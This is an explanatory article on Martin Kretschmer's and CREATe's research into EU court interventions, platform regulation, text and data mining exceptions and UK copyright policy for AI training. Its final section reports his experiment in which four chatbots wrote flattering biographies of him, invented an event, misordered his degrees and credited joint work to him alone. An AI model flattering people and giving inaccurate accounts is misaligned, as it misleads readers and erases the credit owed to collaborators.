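When a national court is unsure what an EU copyright rule means, it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, whose answer then guides courts in every member state. Before the Court answers, the European Commission and any member state may submit arguments, even if the dispute does not involve them. A government can therefore try to shape the law across Europe without winning a vote on new legislation.

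Marcella Favale, Kretschmer and Paul Torremans, a law professor at Nottingham, studied whether governments' interventions influence the Court's copyright decisions. They examined 170 documents from 42 cases registered between 1998 and 2015, and published the results in the *Modern Law Review* in 2020. They used the number of a government's interventions to measure its investment in policy, and the extent to which the Court adopted its arguments to measure its persuasive power. In *New empirical research on Intellectual Property Litigation and Platform Regulation*, Kretschmer reports that France was well ahead on both measures. The three expected Brexit to disturb the balance of the Court's decisions.

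The count of interventions is reliable, and it shows which governments take the Court seriously as a maker of copyright law. Persuasion is much harder to measure, because judges may have reached the same conclusion without a government's argument. The main EU copyright directive calls for a high level of protection, so its text already supports governments that favour strong rights, as France usually does. Governments also choose their cases and may stay out of those they expect to lose. The study therefore shows whose arguments the Court agreed with, but not that France changed the Court's mind.

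### From copyright to platforms

By the time that study appeared, Kretschmer was also working on the regulation of online platforms with Philip Schlesinger, a Glasgow professor of cultural policy, and the legal scholar Ula Furgał. Britain was planning new rules for harmful content and for the market power of technology companies, and several regulators had a claim to enforce them. The three analysed eight official reports from 2018 to 2020 to identify the companies and harms that concerned the authorities, then examined the legal powers of the regulators named in them.

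Of the 4,325 references to companies in the eight reports, 3,320 were to Google, Facebook or their subsidiaries. Chinese companies appeared 61 times and British ones not at all. Kretschmer concluded that Britain was designing its rules in response to two American firms. The counts probably overstate this focus a little, because one of the reports was the competition authority's study of digital advertising, a market the two firms dominated. Still, rules designed around two very large firms may suit smaller platforms badly.

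The reports also listed nearly 100 online harms, many without a clear legal basis. A platform that has to remove harmful material must decide what counts as harmful. Kretschmer and Erickson had already pointed to the "deep tension" in regulating platforms while giving them regulatory tasks such as monitoring and filtering. The same issue had arisen earlier in copyright, when the EU made some platforms liable for what their users upload. In 2026, Kretschmer and Schlesinger released a paper on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which British regulators coordinate their work on digital services.

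### Colleagues and scholarly bodies

Three of Kretschmer's former doctoral students now teach law at Glasgow. Amy Thomas, who leads the surveys of authors' earnings, wrote her thesis on the copyright user. Zihao Li compared how the EU and China deal with prices set by algorithms, and Aline Iramina studied the transparency of algorithms that enforce copyright. Others have gone to universities including Exeter, Lancaster, Trinity College Dublin and Auckland. Most doctoral projects include some empirical work, and Kretschmer often supervises them jointly with another department or outside organisation, such as the National Library of Scotland.

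He was president of the European Policy for Intellectual Property association in 2015/16 and hosted its 2015 conference in Glasgow. Like CREATe, the association brings together economists, lawyers and political scientists. He is also a member of the European Copyright Society, a smaller group of about 20 legal scholars. CREATe's profile of him dates his invitation to join to 2012, while his university page lists him as a member from 2015. Since 2014 he has also sat on the expert advisory group on research at the Intellectual Property Office, whose use of evidence he criticised at the symposium.

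Kretschmer remains CREATe's director and Professor of Intellectual Property Law. In September 2026, CREATe (2026) announced that he was leaving the board of the European association and that Erickson, now deputy director, would join it. At the association's conference in Turin that month, Furgał and Thomas were due to present a study of whether platforms' terms of use are redefining originality, the quality a work needs for copyright protection.

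Erickson's paper for the same conference is about DeviantArt, a website where artists can tag their pictures to keep them out of AI training. He collected 25,000 images uploaded in March and April 2026 to find out which artists use the tag and whether their work is more or less popular than the rest. Meletti holds a £199,080 fellowship in partnership with the British Film Institute, the National Library of Scotland and the British Library. He is examining whether AI researchers could use copyrighted collections inside secure computing environments controlled by the institutions.

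## From data mining to AI training, 2018 to 2026

CREATe was studying copyright and machine learning well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Much of the early work came from Thomas Margoni, a lawyer then at the centre. People need no permission to remember what they learn from a language textbook, but a computer has to copy the book to learn from it. *Artificial Intelligence, Machine learning and EU copyright law* (Margoni 2018) describes the process. Developers collect a large body of texts, convert the files into a format their software can read, and often label the words, for instance as nouns or verbs. The training program then analyses the texts, usually making temporary copies, and saves the patterns it finds in a new file, the trained model. Under EU law, even a temporary copy of as few as eleven words from a work can infringe copyright.

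Copyright covers an author's expression but not the facts and patterns in a text. Several countries therefore have an exception that permits the copying needed for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Since 2014 British law has let people mine works to which they have lawful access, but only for non-commercial research. The EU adopted two exceptions in 2019, both of which require lawful access. The first lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and contracts cannot override it. The second lets everyone else mine works for any purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out, which for online works means using a machine-readable signal.

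The European Commission's original 2016 proposal contained only the research exception. Kretschmer and Margoni criticised it in an article for The Conversation in May 2018, and returned to the subject in 2022 in a long paper in *GRUR International*, "A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions". They objected that the directive defined mining so broadly that almost all AI development based on data would depend on an exception. In their view, nobody should need an exception to extract information from a work. They also predicted that developers who wanted to avoid licence fees would train on older and more biased data, or import models trained abroad.

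Importing models has become normal, at least in Britain. Large AI firms told the UK Government that they train their main models elsewhere, usually in the United States, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But energy prices and the location of computing equipment also influence that choice, so it is hard to tell how much copyright contributes to it.

### Four stages of a model's life

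In *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç first looked at what developers do with their data, then asked which laws apply. Pinar Oruç first drafted the case studies as a postdoctoral researcher at CREATe, within the reCreating Europe project. Most of the research dates from 2020 and 2021, and the three updated it in September 2023.

One case was housing research that uses Airbnb listings, for example to study which neighbourhoods are vulnerable to a switch from long to short lets. Airbnb's terms forbid automated collection, and academics often cannot access its data interface. Some rely instead on Inside Airbnb, a public-interest project that appears to depend on American law to gather the listings without permission. The other cases were language models and the image recognition software that platforms use to detect nudity or violence.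 The same sequence appeared in all three.

| Stage | What developers do | Where copyright applies |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Download or scrape texts, pictures and listings | Copying needs permission or an exception; website terms and the EU's separate database right may also restrict it |
| Organising data | Convert files, split up texts, resize pictures, add labels | Each step can create another copy, and some changes may count as adaptations |
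| Training | Run a program that extracts patterns | The exception for temporary copies does not cover those kept so that others can check the results |
| Operating the model | Let people use the model to classify or generate material | The model or its output may reproduce parts of protected works |

Courts disagree about the last stage. In a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA, a Munich court held that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics. The High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, contained no copies of Getty Images' photographs. That judgment was under appeal in March 2026. The cases concerned different models, so both findings could be correct.

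Kretschmer and colleagues focused mainly on the collection of data. Under the EU's research exception, a publisher cannot forbid mining by a university that subscribes to its journals, but it can refuse to sell the subscription or set a price that includes the value of mining. It can also offer a slow data interface to ordinary subscribers and a better one to those who pay more. The exception therefore gives researchers less freedom than it seems to, especially where one company controls material they cannot get elsewhere.

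Legal uncertainty also encourages secrecy. At a project workshop in 2021, the researchers heard of commercial developers whose lawyers told them to "mine everything and then destroy the training material", because it is very hard to prove infringement from the finished model. This account does not show how common the advice was, but it does show why an author may never find out whether a developer used her book.

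The three expected Europe to move towards licensing for all AI training, whatever exceptions were available. They thought this would benefit large rightsholders and AI firms, and make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market. They also argued that payment for any one work would be tiny because a model learns from so many, and that creators seemed to be asking society to pay for "the total sum of available human expression, for a second time". A year later, Kretschmer proposed a new right to payment for creators.

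### Liability in place of perfect data

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Kretschmer also took part in a wider debate about how to regulate AI. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) criticised the draft Act for treating AI like a toy or a machine whose maker can foresee the dangers. He wrote it with Tobias Kretschmer, a professor of strategy in Munich; Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt; and Christian Peukert, who studies digitisation in Lausanne. A footnote explains that, despite the shared surnames, none of them are related.

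The Commission's draft required the data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The four replied that developers can identify errors only if they know the truth from a better source. Even a collection of everything on the internet lacks what people keep behind paywalls or withhold for privacy. Accurate data also go out of date. The final Act partly meets this objection by requiring data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible".

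They were equally doubtful about human oversight. People cannot check millions of decisions, and a sample will probably miss rare but serious failures. Reviewers may notice a harmful result too late. Reviewing disturbing material can damage moderators' mental health, and experts who could judge difficult cases have more valuable work to do. The final Act kept the requirement for human oversight. These objections are good reasons not to rely on a human reviewer as the only safeguard, but weaker reasons to drop the requirement for, say, a welfare office that makes a few hundred decisions a week.

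They proposed instead making companies pay for or correct the harm, and deciding who is liable based on where the problem with the data came from and whether the system keeps learning.

| Source of the problem | System trained once, such as a number-plate reader | System updated continuously, such as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events or gaps in the data | Developer | Developer |
| People manipulating the system, or other strategic behaviour | Deployer | Developer and deployer together |

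The developer of a car park's camera system has to supply an update if a country changes the design of its number plates, but the car park's operator bears the loss if drivers use fake plates. A chatbot's developer is responsible for poor coverage of a minor language, but shares liability with the company offering the service if users feed the chatbot biased material. Kretschmer and colleagues wanted developers to escape liability only if they had sufficiently disclosed their data.

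This proposal is simpler than the EU's risk categories and gives companies a reason to keep records. But it depends on victims noticing the harm and making a claim. Someone whom a biased system turns down for a loan may never learn why, and a human reviewer may never see the pattern either. The proposal has also had little success in legislation. The EU extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, but the Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

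Since August 2025, the final Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. The Commission's template covers the types and amounts of data, the main public datasets and the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), but does not require a list of works. An author can learn from the summary that a developer used a particular collection of books, but may have to find out elsewhere whether it included hers.

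### Free in the laboratory, licensed on the market

In December 2024 the UK government proposed an exception similar to the EU's, with an opt-out for rightsholders and a duty on developers to be more open about their data. CREATe sent its response on 25 February 2025. Kretschmer's 11 co-authors included Meletti, Bently, Erickson and Thomas. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025) rejected the opt-out as technically difficult, expensive and an obstacle to new companies, and made three proposals:

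- Commercial use would remain opt-in, so that developers need permission. The existing exception would expand from non-commercial research to all research before a product enters the market.
- At market entry, developers would have to disclose what they had used and obtain licences.
- Authors, artists and performers would have a right to equitable remuneration, a share of what AI developers pay their publishers or producers.

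The response relied partly on CREATe's count, published the day before, of publicly announced deals between AI developers and content owners. News publishers accounted for 68 per cent of the deals from March 2023 to February 2025, image suppliers for 14 per cent and academic publishers for 7 per cent. OpenAI and Perplexity announced more deals than the big technology companies, possibly because firms like Google and Meta can use data from their own services. Many deals covered private or restricted material rather than works that anyone can read online. Announced deals are a poor guide to the whole market because companies can keep contracts secret.

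The authors concluded that licensing would spread whatever Britain did, but that little of the money was visibly reaching creators, whose earnings had already fallen sharply. This explains much of the apparent change in Kretschmer's position since 2022. He and Margoni had argued that information should be free to extract, while the 2025 response accepts that companies will pay for content and tries to protect research and creators within that system. The response was a joint document, so he may not have agreed with every compromise in it.

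Suppose a Glasgow research group trains a model on 5,000 recent novels to answer questions about Scottish fiction. Current British law lets the group copy novels it has lawful access to, as long as the research is non-commercial. But the group cannot share the collection with a second university or develop the model with a software company. Under CREATe's plan, all three could work on the model without asking the novels' publishers. Once the company started selling the tool to schools, it would have to say which novels it had used and obtain licences. The novelists would receive part of the fees even if they had signed away their copyright, much as British performers are entitled to a payment when broadcasters play their records.

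If a publisher refuses, the company may be unable to remove a novel from the finished model without retraining the model, as Kretschmer and colleagues had pointed out in 2024. The publisher could then demand a fee close to the cost of retraining, even if the novel contributed almost nothing. A sensible company would negotiate earlier, which would remove some of the benefit of free research.

It is also unclear when a product enters the market. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and other developers give away models that anyone can run on a laptop. CREATe acknowledged that copyright is hard to enforce against people who train models locally before selling anything. Without a precise definition of market entry, companies would have a strong incentive to prolong the research stage.

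### Objections from both sides

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, supported an exception with an opt-out in April 2025. It compared commercial models that learn from the open web with professionals who profit from what they read there, and warned that strict British rules would push development abroad. Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, has also supported an exception with an opt-out. Such an exception would at least let developers use a work without having to find its owner, unless the owner objected. CREATe's plan would not allow this for commercial products.

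The value of this depends on how many owners opt out. Developers gain little if most do, and owners have no real choice if few do because the process is too difficult. Opting out is hard in practice because copies of a song can appear on thousands of websites and its co-writers may disagree. OpenAI complained to the government that developers would have to check and retrain repeatedly if owners could opt out at any time.

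The threat of competition from abroad is more serious for CREATe's plan. A company can train a model in the United States, where developers rely on the "fair use" defence, and sell the service in Britain. Under the Getty judgment, importing a model does not infringe copyright unless the model contains copies. Britain would therefore need new legislation to require licences for most leading models when they enter the market. CREATe hoped to address this with transparency obligations, but disclosure alone does not require developers to pay. The UK Government feared that applying British copyright to training abroad would lead some providers to withhold their models, which would also hurt the start-ups that build on them.

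Many creators, by contrast, want licences in all cases. The trade body UK Music told the government that consent must be "obtained, never assumed". Free research would weaken that principle and could cost publishers money. UK academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial licences for text and data mining in 2021, according to the Publishers Association. Some of this probably came from companies doing research, such as pharmaceutical firms, which would no longer need to pay extra for mining under CREATe's plan. The association's later report describes a well-established and growing licensing market, according to UKSG's *Content Superpower* (2026). The association is an interested party, but if a government makes commercial research free, it should expect publishers to try to recover the loss through higher subscriptions.

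Equitable remuneration would help only creators whose works are part of a deal. HarperCollins reportedly offered $5,000 per book for AI training, split equally between author and publisher. That is a useful sum for a writer, but most individual photographers and illustrators have no large company negotiating for them. Bournemouth's CIPPM instead suggested to the government a broad exception combined with a levy on AI systems. This could reach more people, but it would also raise a question Kretschmer had met with levies on blank discs and printers, namely who should pay whom, and how much.

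### The government changes its mind

Of the 11,520 responses to the consultation, 81 per cent preferred stronger copyright with licences required in all cases, 10 per cent wanted no change, and 3 per cent supported the government's opt-out. Many people sent template letters, so these figures show how well the creative industries organised rather than what the public thinks. In *Copyright and AI in the UK*, the journal version of CREATe's response, Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025) called the opt-out proposal a missed opportunity for a more straightforward innovation policy.

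On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, but it did not name a new preference. It planned to collect more evidence, work with the industry on good practice for transparency, and not intervene in the licensing market for the time being.

In the report, the UK Government quotes CREATe on the limits of the research exception, describes the plan for free research before market entry, and uses the count of licensing deals. It also lists CREATe, along with the Musicians' Union, among the supporters of equitable remuneration. But the government adopted none of the three proposals. The closest it came was to consider a narrower exception for science and research, which might exclude models whose output competes with the works they were trained on. CREATe's arguments may have helped to discredit the opt-out, but opposition from the creative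 industries and a long dispute in Parliament probably mattered far more.

### A chatbot before the European court

The European Copyright Society published an opinion on copyright and generative AI in early 2025, while Kretschmer chaired it. The Society considered it unsettled how far the EU's data mining exceptions cover generative models and how creators should be paid. In 2026 it also commented on Like Company v Google (C-250/25), the first case in which a national court asked the EU's Court of Justice about generative AI and copyright.

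Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over a chatbot's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether showing such a summary communicates the article to the public. It also asked whether training the chatbot involved copying in the legal sense and, if so, whether the mining exception with the opt-out applies. Its final question was whether Google is responsible for a summary the chatbot produces at a user's request. The Court of Justice had not answered by March 2026, when the UK Government was still waiting for it to clarify the EU exceptions.

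A broad reading of the exception would leave European publishers relying on their opt-outs. A narrow reading would bring the EU closer to the opt-in system that CREATe recommends for Britain, but without that system's wider freedom for research. British courts would not have to follow either reading.

### Four biographies by chatbot

Kretschmer ran a small experiment for the CIPPM book in 2025, under the title "Was Martin Kretschmer fairly trained?" He asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, for a 1,000-word summary of his career and methods. He then asked how his time at Bournemouth had influenced him.

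He was pleased with some of the answers. ChatGPT connected his Bournemouth years with the move from interpreting law to measuring its effects, and he thought this contained "an important kernel of truth". Copilot and Gemini named his early research on media economics and his training in philosophy as influences, and he said he would think about this. But the chatbots also got his degrees in the wrong order and made things up. Gemini described a 2015 event at CIPPM in which he had played no part, apparently confusing it with the 2012 symposium on evidence.

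He was more struck by the flattery, which he called "Linkedin speak". He suspected that the companies had designed their chatbots to avoid defaming people. Another possible explanation is that chatbots learn from university web pages and conference biographies, which are also flattering. The answers gave most space to his work as a centre director involved in public policy, and less to his studies of the European court or the history of copyright.

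The absence of other people bothered him most. All four chatbots praised his collaborative approach but presented joint publications as if he had been the only or main author. He mentioned Erickson's parody research and the study of Wikipedia images, which Heald had designed. One attempt with four chatbots cannot show how often such mistakes occur, and the chatbots had no access to conversations that nobody had written down. But Heald is listed first on the article about Wikipedia images, so that credit was available to find.
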